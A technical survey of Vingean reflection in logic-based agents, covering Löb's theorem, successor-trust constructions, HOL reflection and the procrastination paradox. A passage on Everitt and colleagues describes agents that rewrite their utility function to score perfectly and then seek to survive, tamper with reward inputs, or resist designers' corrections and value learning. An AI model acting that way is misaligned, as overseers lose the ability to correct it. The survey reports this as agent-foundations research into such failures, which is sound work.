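An agent's trust in its own source code matters whenever it examines itself. Arbital calls an agent reflectively stable if it already thinks the way it wants to think. Many proof-based agents are not reflectively stable. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a forum post about a MIRI workshop, notes that most logical agents with a strong safety requirement would want to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future. An agent on the ladder has a milder version of this problem. It can trust an agent one rung down but not itself, so each time it reads its own code, it has a reason to replace itself with something weaker.

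The outside prover in the fourth test can be the agent's own earlier self. Suppose an agent runs short of memory and writes its theorems in a notebook, without the proofs. A week later it finds φ there. It can infer that it once proved φ, which gives it □φ, but it has no general way to get from □φ to φ, so it has to prove φ again. The post calls this the notebook problem. In the related imitation problem, an agent facing a long calculation sees an exact copy of itself in the same situation take action a. The agent knows that its copy takes only provably safe actions, but it still cannot use this to skip the calculation.

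Nik Weaver proposed that an agent should act on □φ, □□φ and so on as if each were φ. This solves the notebook problem, because an extra box doesn't change what the agent does. The imitation problem remains, because the agent can prove that its copy had a proof of safety with some number of boxes, but it cannot find the number by watching the copy.

One commenter on the post doubted that the agent should imitate its copy. Suppose a perfect predictor tells an agent that it is about to take action a. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that a is safe and takes it, whatever a is. The post's author ruled out this example by adding the condition that the copy must have made the decision on its own, or the chain of copies must end with one that did. The commenter's broader point, that some version of the agent must actually have done the verification, still seems right.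 The self-referential OK rule, which let an agent prove every action OK, failed because it lacked this requirement.

### Inference that preserves truth

The successor's reasoning must lead from true premises only to true conclusions, but it can use different steps from the parent's. Suppose an agent wants to replace its proof checker with one that adds large numbers in hardware and accepts the result as a single step. PA has a long proof of every correct sum, so the old checker could verify everything the new one accepts, given enough time.

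Milawa, a theorem prover, works on this principle. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) explains that a user can replace Milawa's entire proof checker after proving that every sentence provable with the new checker was already provable with the old one. Logicians call such a change conservative. To approve it, an agent has to prove only "if the new checker accepts φ, then □φ", not "if □φ, then φ", so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. Wei Dai proposed essentially the same test for Gödel machines in 2004.

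Conservative changes have two drawbacks. They show that the new checker is as good as the old one but not that the old one was good, which was Yudkowsky's objection to Dai. They also rule out any gain in mathematical strength, so an agent that starts with PA could never switch to a checker that accepts a proof of Goodstein's theorem.

Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a different standard for a future extensible version of HOL, a logic that several theorem provers use. The agent would have to prove that the new checker is sound, meaning that whatever it accepts is true. This could allow stronger mathematics, but the agent needs an assumption beyond the axioms of the new checker's logic. They assume a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the ordinary axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. They leave open how the two standards compare in practice.

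### Observations that the parent lacks

A successor usually learns things that its parent did not know. Suppose the required sum in the register example is on a card that only the successor will see. T alone no longer determines which pairs are good. The successor reads 8 on the card, adds "the card shows 8" to its axioms, and proves that 2 and 6 are a good pair.

The parent has to approve this without knowing the number on the card. By an elementary rule of logic, if T plus "the card shows n" proves Good(b), then T alone proves "if the card shows n, then b is good". So for every number n and every action b, the parent can show that if the successor reads n and takes b, then

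□(the card shows n → Good(b))

If the parent could trust T's proofs, it could remove the box. It would then still need to know that the card shows n. Checking proofs cannot establish this, so the parent has to know something about the successor's camera.

When every observation has the same form, such as a number on a card, the parent can state this requirement in the language of T. If the successor may add any sentence about its surroundings, such as a report from another agent, the parent needs to state that every sentence the successor adds is true, which the language of arithmetic cannot express. In set theory, the parent can treat the surroundings as a set of objects with relations among them and define truth for sentences about those objects. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's trust lemma, which covers successors with sensors, needs set theory. Roughly, if the added sentences are true and the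 successor has derived Good(b) from them in a theory the parent trusts, the parent can conclude that b is good. The lemma does not get around Löb's theorem, because the parent still needs a theory it can trust.

A false observation can do more harm than a missing one. If a faulty camera reports both that the card shows 8 and that it shows 9, and the successor adds both claims to its axioms, the axioms become inconsistent and the successor can prove every action good. A more cautious successor would add only sentences such as "the camera reported 8" and then use its axioms about cameras to decide what follows.

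Adding true observations to T never removes a theorem, so a successor that learns more can still prove everything its parent proved. Agents that use probabilities don't have this guarantee, because a new fact can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before.

### The goal, and requirements added to it

The parent's argument allows the successor's goal to differ from the parent's goal, G. Suppose the successor acts only on proofs that an action achieves G and also meets a further requirement B. An action that does both achieves G, so the parent can approve this successor as easily as one with goal G alone. The parent cannot approve a successor that acts on proofs of B alone, unless the parent can prove that B implies G.

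In the register example, B might be "the first number is larger". The successor then writes 6 and 2, and the parent gets its $20. If B is "the first number is odd", no pair qualifies, so the successor never writes anything and the parent gets $0. The parent will approve this successor too, because it only checks that the successor reaches G or disturbs nothing. Each later successor can add a requirement but cannot drop the ones before it, so after many generations the agents may do nothing. B could also be something the designers would hate. If G covers only the registers, a successor could fill them correctly while opening both furnace valves.

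The parent is this tolerant because its goal is all or nothing and it accepts inaction. An agent that maximizes expected utility would rate the successor that never acts lower for losing the $20. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be reached if the system's future versions also pursue it. Everitt and colleagues formalized this argument and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate their future in a particular way.

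In the model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the program, or the utility function, that will govern the next action. One example is a chess-playing agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 each turn. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

The decision depends on the type of agent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each turn's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, so a future with a reward of 1 every turn is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Honest play earns an average of 0.6 per turn, for a discounted total of 6. If the agent rewrites its utility function, it still makes a normal move this turn, but afterward it no longer cares about chess and earns 0.1 per turn.

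| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, as if its present program will choose every later move | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, with later moves as the new program would choose them | 6 | 1.5 |

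The hedonistic agent rewrites itself, which Everitt and colleagues prove is always optimal by its own standard. They warn that, in the worst case, it would then aim only to survive so that it could keep receiving its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent does not change its utility function.

The proof for the realistic agent goes one turn at a time. Suppose the agent is choosing optimally by its original utility function. It gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so adopting a program that would choose worse after even one of them would lower its expected utility. The program it adopts therefore also chooses optimally for every observation that could come next, and the same argument applies on the following turn.

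Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent will not modify its utility function if it only makes changes that strictly increase value. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition. Their realistic agent can break ties in any way and still make only harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves the same. Designers therefore don't have to penalize self-modification, and such a penalty could also discourage useful changes.

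The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each change will affect it. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that losing gives a high reward, because this changes the input to the utility function, not the function itself. It is also not always good for an agent to keep its goal. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they want it to learn its values over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. Soares and Fallenstein note that making the agent uncertain about its values does not remove the problem, since it would still resist changes to the framework that handles the uncertainty.

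Löb's theorem never comes up in this work because the realistic agent does not follow the Vingean principle. To evaluate a new program, the agent has to know what the program would do after every possible series of observations. The result shows which goal an agent would want its successor to have, but not how the agent could recognize that goal in a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

### The proposer and the checker

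The agents in Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* have a proposer and a checker, a design that a later forum post, *a simple model of the loebstacle*, calls a "suggester-verifier architecture". The proposer looks for promising actions by any method and supplies a proof for each. The checker allows an action only if its proof is correct. The parent can then establish steps 1 and 2 of its argument by examining the checker alone, even if the successor's proposer is new, enormous and impossible to understand. The successor therefore has to preserve the checker, but most gains in intelligence can come from better proposers.

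An untrusted proposer still determines which of the provably good actions the agent takes. If it only suggests actions with some further property B, the effect is the same as adding B to the goal.

Designers also have to decide whether the proof checker may change. Fallenstein and Kumar consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an update. In the simpler design, the system requires a proof that the update is safe until the next replacement, and it compares the code to confirm that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is either unchanged or removed. The designers then need to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. This design resembles the split rule in that it specially protects one part of the program.

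In the more general design, the system accepts any update that comes with a proof that the whole new version, including its replacement mechanism, is safe. To verify this system, the designers need a form of the soundness schema that they can reapply for each later version. An ordinary large-cardinal assumption does not provide one, because it justifies proofs from the ordinary axioms but not proofs that rely on the assumption itself.

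Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies the same division to programs that modify the interpreter running them. A person, a language model or a search procedure can propose a change. A small trusted program, the gate, accepts the change only if it comes with the required evidence. In Amin's main example, the evidence is a proof, checked by the theorem prover Lean, that the change extends the language without altering what existing programs do. One proposal lets a number be used as a function, so that applying 2 to 3 and 4 yields 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. The gate accepts it, and 1 + 2 still equals 3. The gate rejects another proposal, which would double every numerical result and make 1 + 2 equal 6, because no proof can show that it leaves existing programs unchanged.

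Amin's gate can also change. The interpreters form a tower, and each gate applies criteria stored one level up. A program may propose new criteria, but they must pass the gate at that higher level. As on the ladder of theories, no level approves changes to its own standards. Amin lists the proof theory of repeating such steps as an open question.

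## Two constructions in which trust never runs out

On the ladder of theories, every chain of successors eventually ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper also presents two constructions in which the chain can go on forever. In Marcello Herreshoff's, the theories keep getting weaker but never become weaker than PA. In Benja Fallenstein's, every successor uses the same theory as its parent. Neither contradicts Löb's theorem, because the parent's trust depends on a condition that the parent cannot prove will always hold.

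In this section, one theory "trusts" another if it proves the other's soundness schema in the uniform form that step 3 of the parent's argument requires.

### Why the simplest endless sequence is inconsistent

Theories cannot prove one another's consistency in a small ring. If T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, T₁ proves that T₂ is, and T₂ proves that T₀ is, then T₀ can chain these proofs together to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids (Łełyk and Walsh 2025, *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*).

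So the sequence has to go on without repeating. Let Tₙ be PA together with this axiom for every φ:

if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ

This numbering reverses the ladder's, so higher numbers mean weaker theories. A parent that reasons in T₅ could trust a successor that reasons in T₆, which could trust one that reasons in T₇, and so on.

The definition determines what each theory proves, even though T₀ refers to T₁, which refers to T₂, and so on with no starting point. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, wrote up a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that some sequence fits the definition and that any two sequences that fit it prove the same theorems. Unfortunately, a sequence of inconsistent theories fits. If Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, it proves every φ, so the axioms of Tₙ yield every φ, and Tₙ is inconsistent too. Since all sequences that fit prove the same theorems,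 every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem gives the same result directly. Let D be the statement "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves D. Each Tₙ contains PA, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1. Tₙ then proves 0 = 1 by its own axiom. So if PA proves D, D is true. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves D.

### Herreshoff's infinite descent

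Herreshoff made the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF". Now Tₙ is PA together with this axiom for every φ:

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ)

If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each instance by decoding n and checking that it does not code a contradiction in ZF. A parent that reasons in T₅ makes this check for 5 and can then carry out step 3 for a successor that reasons in T₆. That successor can do the same for one that reasons in T₇.

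But PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, because that would prove ZF consistent. This blocks the argument from Löb's theorem. Assuming that PA proves D, we can now derive in PA only that Tₙ is inconsistent for every n where ψ(n) holds. If ψ(n) failed for some n, the extra axioms of Tₙ would have no effect, and Tₙ would be equivalent to PA.

The choice of ZF matters. Suppose ψ(n) instead meant that n does not code a contradiction in PA. If ψ(n) holds, the old argument applies. If it fails, PA is inconsistent, and so is Tₙ, which contains PA. PA could carry out the argument in both cases, so every theory in the sequence would again be inconsistent.

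To show that the sequence with ZF is consistent, we first reason inside ZF:

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it.
2. Then ψ(n) is false, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA.
3. ψ(n−1) is true, so Tₙ₋₁ is PA with the soundness schema for PA, which is PA+1 on the ladder. Likewise Tₙ₋₂ is PA+2, and so on up to T₀, which is PA+n.
4. Every finite rung of this ladder is consistent, so T₀ is consistent.

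ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. This is a true halting claim, so ZF proves it, and hence ZF proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF is then inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of the other theories follows one at a time. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and if T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove that as well and so be inconsistent.

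Łełyk and Walsh give this proof for a nearly identical sequence by the logician Albert Visser, where the condition is that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF.

Agents in this sequence never suffer the losses that agents on the ladder do. T₇ contains PA, so T₆ contains PA+1 and T₅ contains PA+2. Since the sequence never ends, every Tₙ contains every finite rung by the same reasoning. Every agent in the sequence can prove Goodstein's theorem. Each successor still loses something, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, but Tₙ₊₁ does not prove its own consistency.

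### The false belief that comes with it

Every theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let I be the statement "ZF is inconsistent", which means that ψ(n) is false for some n. Suppose PA proves that every theory in the sequence proves I. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves I, so by its axiom Tₙ proves ψ(n) → I. Tₙ also proves ¬ψ(n) → I, by the definition of I, so it proves I. This argument can be formalized in PA for all n, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that every theory in the sequence proves I.

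If ZF is consistent, the halting claim I is false. Each Tₙ then proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, one at a time, but also proves that one of them is false. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" has the same defect. The designers think the agent's theory is consistent because they think ZF is consistent, but the agent believes ZF is inconsistent.

The agent can also prove that trust in the successor ends at some later Tₙ, though this happens at no standard number n. In a nonstandard model of T₀, the sequence has a nonstandard number of steps, so moving from each theory to its successor never reaches the end in a standard number of steps.

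Fallenstein and Paul Christiano repaired this defect at a workshop in December 2013 by asking for less trust. As Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, explains, Tₙ now has just one axiom beyond those of PA:

ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

A variation of the earlier proof shows that all these theories are consistent. Since Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the extra axiom of Tₙ is true, so the theories are also sound. In particular, none of them proves that ZF is inconsistent.

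A parent only needs to know that its successor's theory is consistent to trust the never-claims that theory proves, because a consistent theory cannot prove a false never-claim. T₅ proves that T₆ is consistent, so a parent using T₅ can conclude that the furnace program never opens both valves if T₆ proves it. Agents with goals of this form can therefore build successors forever without any false beliefs about numbers. This construction does not cover goals that require something to happen eventually.

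These theories lose only a limited amount of strength. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, which indicates roughly how far into the ordinals the theory can prove that every descent must end. Fallenstein points out that this ordinal never increases along the sequence. An ordinal cannot keep decreasing forever, so from some point on it stays the same. Fallenstein conjectured that it equals PA's ordinal throughout. The new theories are weaker than Herreshoff's in an important way, since none of these agents can prove Goodstein's theorem. Adding true never-claims to PA, however many, is not enough to prove it.

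The repaired sequence can avoid set theory if ψ(n) is the statement that n does not code a contradiction in T₀ itself. One then needs to believe only that PA is consistent, that PA remains consistent when "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom, and so on.

### Which endless chains can exist

Herreshoff's agents trust their successors about everything but have a false belief, while Fallenstein's have no false belief but trust their successors only about never-claims. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) explain how much of this tradeoff is unavoidable. For statements of increasing complexity, they ask whether a program can list an endless sequence of theories in which each theory trusts the next about statements of that complexity.

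| Kind of statement | Example | Is there an endless sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Never-claim (Π1) | The program never opens both valves. | Yes, even with theories that are sound |
| "Always finishes" (Π2) | Whatever number the operator enters, the program finishes. | Yes, with theories that prove no false statement of this kind |
| "Always settles" (Π3) | Whatever question the operator enters, the program's answer eventually stops changing. | No, unless the first theory already proves a false statement of this kind |

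Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had already answered the question in the first row. The second row is Pakhomov and Walsh's own construction, which lies between Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's. Each theory in it contains the statement that a certain fragment of PA proves a false halting claim. This statement is false, but it doesn't lead the theory to prove that a program halts when it doesn't. An agent that cared about whether programs halt could use such a sequence, but it would hold a false belief about part of PA.

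To prove the result in the third row, let E be the statement that some program lists a sequence of the forbidden kind, in which the first theory, T₀, proves only true "always settles" claims. If we remove T₀, each remaining theory still trusts the next. This is an "always finishes" claim, since for every n a search for the relevant proof in Tₙ succeeds. T₀ cannot refute a true claim of this kind without proving a false claim of a kind it is supposed to get right. T₀ also proves that T₁ is reliable about "always settles" claims. So T₀ is consistent with the claim that the shortened sequence is also of the forbidden kind, which means that E is consistent with arithmetic. Arithmetic plus E therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and E is false.

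So no programmable version of Herreshoff's sequence can keep full trust and avoid error. The theorem does not establish that the error must be a false halting claim, the simplest kind of statement a consistent theory can get wrong. The second row shows that a chain with less trust can at least avoid false halting claims.

A parent is also limited in what it can know in advance about the first row. Pakhomov and Walsh give a new proof that if a program lists such a sequence, starting from a consistent theory, elementary arithmetic cannot prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. In Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's sequences, each parent can confirm its own link by checking ψ(n) for its own n, but no parent can confirm all the later links together, which is what a designer would most like to do before starting the chain.

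The limits are stricter for theories that also cover sets of numbers. If each theory must trust the next about all statements of the form "for every set of numbers, …", and all the theories are right about such statements, then no endless sequence exists, whether or not a program can list it. This is because each theory has an ordinal rank, and each successor must have a lower rank than the theory before it, as on the ladder. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) summarizes this research as showing that descending sequences either are complicated to describe or contain unsound theories. The theories that mathematicians actually use seem to line up in order of strength without any endless descents, and all the known exceptions, including Herreshoff's sequence, are artificial.

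Łełyk and Walsh found that some sequences that are harder to describe can get past the limit in the third row. These sequences probably wouldn't help an agent. In one construction, each theory trusts the next under the description "the theory whose axioms pass a certain test", where passing the test is itself a never-claim. A parent that reads its successor's code finds an ordinary list of axioms and would have to prove that they pass. If every parent could prove this, the sequence would be of the kind that Pakhomov and Walsh ruled out.

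### Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's other construction uses a single theory for all generations. It adds a symbol κ (kappa) to the language of PA. κ stands for some whole number, but the axioms never say which. The theory Tκ consists of PA and this axiom for every φ:

κ > 0 → (if Tκ proves φ, then φ with κ − 1 in place of κ)

For example, if κ is positive and Tκ proves "the furnace is safe for κ ticks", then the furnace is safe for κ − 1 ticks. A statement that doesn't mention κ, such as 3 · 5 = 12, stays as it is.

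Tκ is sound in a strong sense, because its theorems are true whichever whole number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number:

- If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because κ > 0 is false.
- Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Rules of inference preserve truth, so all the theorems are also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. A new axiom says that if Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with n in place of κ, and this is what we have just established.

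The second step works because the value of κ does not affect what Tκ proves. A proof is a string of symbols, and κ is the same symbol whatever its value.

Every theorem of Tκ is true for every value of κ, so Tκ cannot prove κ > 0 or κ < 1,000, each of which is false for some κ. For any φ without κ, Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then □φ → φ", and it gets around Löb's theorem because it can never remove the condition. The designers cannot remove it either by making κ > 0 an axiom of the theory that the box refers to, because that theory would then prove □φ → φ for every φ without κ, including 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent.

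An agent that may have no trust at all, because κ could be 0, can still approve successors if its goal also depends on κ. Suppose the agents act at successive ticks of a clock. An agent acting at tick t requires a proof in Tκ that its action does no harm through tick t + κ.

In the register example, the harm is losing $1,000. The parent builds the successor at tick 0, and the successor may write a pair of numbers at tick 1. The parent has to prove that there will be no loss through tick κ. There are two cases:

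- If κ is 0, the parent only has to show that building the successor loses nothing at tick 0, which it can check directly.
- If κ is positive, the successor writes a pair only if it has a proof of no loss through tick 1 + κ. The parent's axiom lets it conclude that there is no loss through tick 1 + (κ − 1), which is tick κ.

The parent loses one tick by trusting the successor's proof. But the successor acts one tick later than the parent, so its guarantee extends one tick further, which offsets the loss. The parent does not need to know in advance which pair the successor will write.

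The successor has the same theory and the same rule, so it can build another agent in the same way. Here are three generations, as the first agent sees them when κ is 3:

| Agent | Acts at tick | Value of κ after each use of trust | Guarantee reaches tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

A fourth agent would act at tick 3 with κ at 0, and the first agent would need to know only that the fourth does no harm at that tick.

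The first agent's proof has to work for every value of κ, so what happens after tick 3 still matters to its decision. Suppose it considers planting a bomb with a 100-tick fuse. The statement "there is no explosion through tick κ" is false when κ is 100, so Tκ cannot prove it, and the agent will not plant the bomb. The same is true of any other fixed delay. Someone outside the system can conclude that the agents' actions are safe for any number of ticks, provided the agents' axioms about the world are true. The agents themselves have no rule for inferring "safe for every number of ticks" from "safe for κ ticks".

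### How the two constructions do on the four tests

| Test | Infinite descent | Parametric polymorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Trust never falls below T | Passes. Every theory contains PA. | Passes. The theory never changes. |
| Belief in general claims | Fails. The agent proves every ψ(n) separately, and also that one is false. | Better, but incomplete. The agent proves nothing false about numbers, but it cannot prove that it will be safe forever. |
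| Trust in its own source code | Fails. An agent with T₅ trusts T₆ but not T₅. | Passes for a copy that acts one tick later. |
| Trust in an outside prover | Fails if the prover uses the agent's own theory, but passes if it uses PA. | Incomplete. Accepting a proof from outside costs one tick. |

The notebook problem is worse under infinite descent than for an ordinary agent. If an agent writes down a theorem while using T₅ and then replaces itself with a successor that uses T₆, the successor would have to trust a theory stronger than its own to use the notes. With parametric polymorphism, as long as κ is positive, the agent can use an old theorem that doesn't mention κ, and when κ is 0 it hardly needs the theorem.

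Parametric polymorphism helps less with the imitation problem. If the agent's copy acts at the same tick t, the agent knows that the copy had a proof of safety through tick t + κ. The agent can then conclude safety only through tick t + κ − 1, one tick short of what its own rule requires. The cancellation works only if the other agent acts later, so copies that act at the same time cannot rely on each other.

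It is also hard to say what an agent would have to believe to reason in Tκ. An agent that uses infinite descent at least has a definite belief, that ZF is inconsistent, although it is very probably false. But κ does not correspond to anything. If the agent thought κ had a particular value, it would have no reason to care about harm after tick κ, and the construction works only because the agent never finds out the value. Parametric polymorphism seems the better of the two, since it doesn't require false mathematics, but it seems more like a device for completing a proof than a description of how a sensible agent would think about its future.

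### A version for a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar built a working version of these ideas in HOL4, a theorem prover for HOL. They describe HOL inside itself. The formulas and proofs of this inner HOL are data, which the user reasons about in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar aim to prove, in outer HOL, theorems of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

Kumar and other colleagues had already proved that anything inner HOL proves is true in every model of it. The new software builds a model in which the inner copy of φ means the same as φ itself. It works up from the formula's smallest parts, proving for each part that the two meanings agree. The automation takes about 1,800 lines of code, plus about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

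The model has to contain a copy of nearly everything in outer HOL, so it needs a very large set. The theorems therefore assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that one cannot reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The software can then produce the theorem for any φ that does not mention the large set. This includes false φ, for which the theorem amounts to saying that inner HOL does not prove φ.

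Used repeatedly, this leads back to the ladder. With one inaccessible cardinal, outer HOL can trust proofs that assume none. With two, one inside the other, it can trust proofs that assume one. Fallenstein and Kumar avoid fixing the height by using a variable t, which plays the role of κ. Let L(t) say that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals (L(0) says only that there is enough room for HOL's basic infinite type). Let S(t, v) say that system v, and any later versions it permits, will behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the present system requires a proof in inner HOL that

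for every t, L(t) → S(t, v)

The software proves in outer HOL that if such a proof exists, then

for every t, L(t + 1) → S(t, v)

Trusting the proof has used up one cardinal. But v has to be safe for only t updates for the present system to be safe for t + 1, because installing v is itself an update. So L(t + 1) is enough to show that the present system is safe for t + 1 updates. The designers check the case of 0 updates directly. The present system therefore meets the same requirement that it imposes on v, and v can impose it on later versions.

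To drop the condition and conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, the designers must assume L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger size that set theorists often study, would provide a model in which this assumption holds. The assumption is strong, but its meaning is easier to explain than that of κ. It concerns which infinite sets exist, and mathematicians can look for reasons to accept or reject it.

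The software proves these trust theorems but does not include an agent or a working self-replacing operating system, which Fallenstein and Kumar left for future work. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), writing the software revealed difficulties that were not obvious from the earlier theory. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets a single definition apply to many types of object, such as lists of numbers and lists of lists. Fallenstein remarked that researchers who work only on the mathematics may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. The next goal was to develop toy models of agents within HOL.

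## The procrastination paradox and logics with restricted self-trust

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Yudkowsky described how this can happen in a short note, *The Procrastination Paradox*, which came out of a December 2013 workshop, according to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). The following year, Fallenstein and Soares developed a version for self-modifying agents and concluded that any solution to the Löbian obstacle must avoid the paradox.

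### The button

An agent wants someone to press a certain button and does not care when. At each tick of a clock that never stops, the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next tick, so waiting amounts to building an identical successor.

Let G be the statement "an agent presses the button at some tick". The agent searches for a proof of G in T up to some large length. If it finds one, it waits, since some agent will press the button anyway. If it finds none, it presses the button.

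Now suppose that T includes its own soundness schema. The agent can then reason as follows, inside T:

1. The search either finds a proof of G or fails.
2. If it fails, the agent presses the button, so G is true.
3. If it finds a proof, then □G, so G is true by the soundness schema.
4. So G is true.

These lines are a proof of G. The agent finds it and waits. At every later tick, the same program runs the same search, finds the same proof and waits again, so no agent ever presses the button and G is false. Because the search takes finitely many steps, T can also prove that every agent waits. T therefore proves both G and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

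The mistake is in step 3, which moves from "provable" to "true", the same move the parent needed to approve its successor. Critch's cooperating programs could make this move safely because they cooperated when they found a proof that they would cooperate. Here, finding the proof makes the agents wait, which makes the proved statement false.

If T is sound and lacks the schema, step 3 fails and T cannot prove G, because a proof would make every agent wait and T would have proved something false. The agent therefore presses the button at the first tick. Fallenstein and Soares see this as an upside to the Löbian obstacle, since the obstacle causes an agent that reasons in ordinary set theory to press the button.

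They also show how unrestricted trust would affect agents with other goals. Each agent in their model has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and takes a different action only if it has a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. If T had its own soundness schema, T could prove by Löb's theorem that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's fallback. If that fallback were doing nothing, the agent could justify opening both furnace valves.

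The paradox depends on an endless series of chances to press the button. If everyone knows that tick 100 is the last, the agent at tick 100 has nobody to rely on and presses it, and the earlier agents were right to wait. The problem still matters for real machines, which don't run forever, because an agent may not know which tick is the last, and if its axioms don't mention a last tick, it will reason as if there were none. People also see immediately that somebody has to press the button, so a logic that doesn't capture this leaves out part of how people reason. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning uses proofs. An early probabilistic logic fails in almost the same way.

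### How the constructions fare

On the ladder of theories, the agents wait for a while and then act. An agent that reasons in T+7 waits because it trusts the next agent, which reasons in T+6. Each later agent waits for the same reason until tick 7. The agent at that tick reasons in T, has no weaker theory to rely on, and presses the button.

Agents that use Herreshoff's infinite descent never press the button. Suppose the agent at tick n reasons in Tₙ and presses the button unless it can prove that someone will press it after tick n. The agent at tick 5 checks the condition ψ(5), which allows it to trust T₆. It knows that the agent at tick 6 will either press the button or find a proof in T₆ that someone presses it later. Because it trusts T₆, it accepts that such a proof would be correct. It therefore concludes that someone will press the button after tick 5, so it waits. The same reasoning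 works at every tick.

These theories are consistent, but each proves a false halting claim about the button, much as it proves the false claim that ZF is inconsistent. In any model of T₅, an agent presses the button at a nonstandard tick that no clock will reach.

Changing the condition ψ would not help as long as trust remains complete. If agents can finish an infinite search, the argument above applies to any endless chain of theories that a program can list and in which each theory trusts the next about every statement. Every theory in the chain proves that someone will press the button, although nobody does. So every such chain contains false theorems, which agrees with the limit that Pakhomov and Walsh found by a different method.

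*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* notes that the two constructions with less trust avoid the paradox. In Fallenstein's repaired sequence, each theory trusts the next only about claims that something never happens. "Someone will press the button" is a halting claim, so an agent cannot trust its successor about it and has to press the button itself. With parametric polymorphism, an agent that reasons in Tκ can prove "if κ is positive, someone will press the button", but it cannot remove the condition. Every theorem of Tκ is true, so Tκ has no proof of G, and the agent presses the button at once.

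This caution is a drawback when delegation is the right choice. Suppose the button is in another building and the agent has to build a robot to press it. Neither kind of agent can approve the robot just because the robot will act on proofs that someone eventually presses the button. The agent needs a more direct argument, such as a proof, based on the robot's program, that the robot will go there and press it.

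A deadline makes delegation easier. If the designers count an unpressed button at tick 100 as a harm, the agents' goal becomes avoiding harm, which parametric polymorphism handles. An agent at tick 99 can leave pressing the button to its successor. The agent at tick 100 must prove that there is no harm through tick 100 + κ, and since κ could be 0, it must ensure that the button is pressed at tick 100.

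Fallenstein and Soares offer another way to make goals fit the repaired sequence, which is to have the agent discount the future. Suppose each tick yields a utility between 0 and 1 and counts half as much as the tick before it, so the most an agent can earn is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If the agent's fallback earns 0.6 at every tick, its total is 1.2, and a rewrite that earns 0.55 at every tick totals 1.1. After five ticks, the fallback has earned about 1.16 and the rewrite about 1.07. Even a perfect score from then on would add only 0.06 to the rewrite's total, too little to catch up. So if a rewrite is worse, a finite calculation will show it. "The rewrite is at least as good as the fallback" is therefore a never-claim, provided a program can compute the utilities and the weights. Each agent in the repaired sequence can trust its successor's proofs of such claims.

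Discounting also removes the incentive to procrastinate. If pressing the button starts a stream of rewards, each tick of waiting loses one. But an agent with these weights nearly ignores the long term, because everything after tick 20 counts for about a millionth as much as the first tick.

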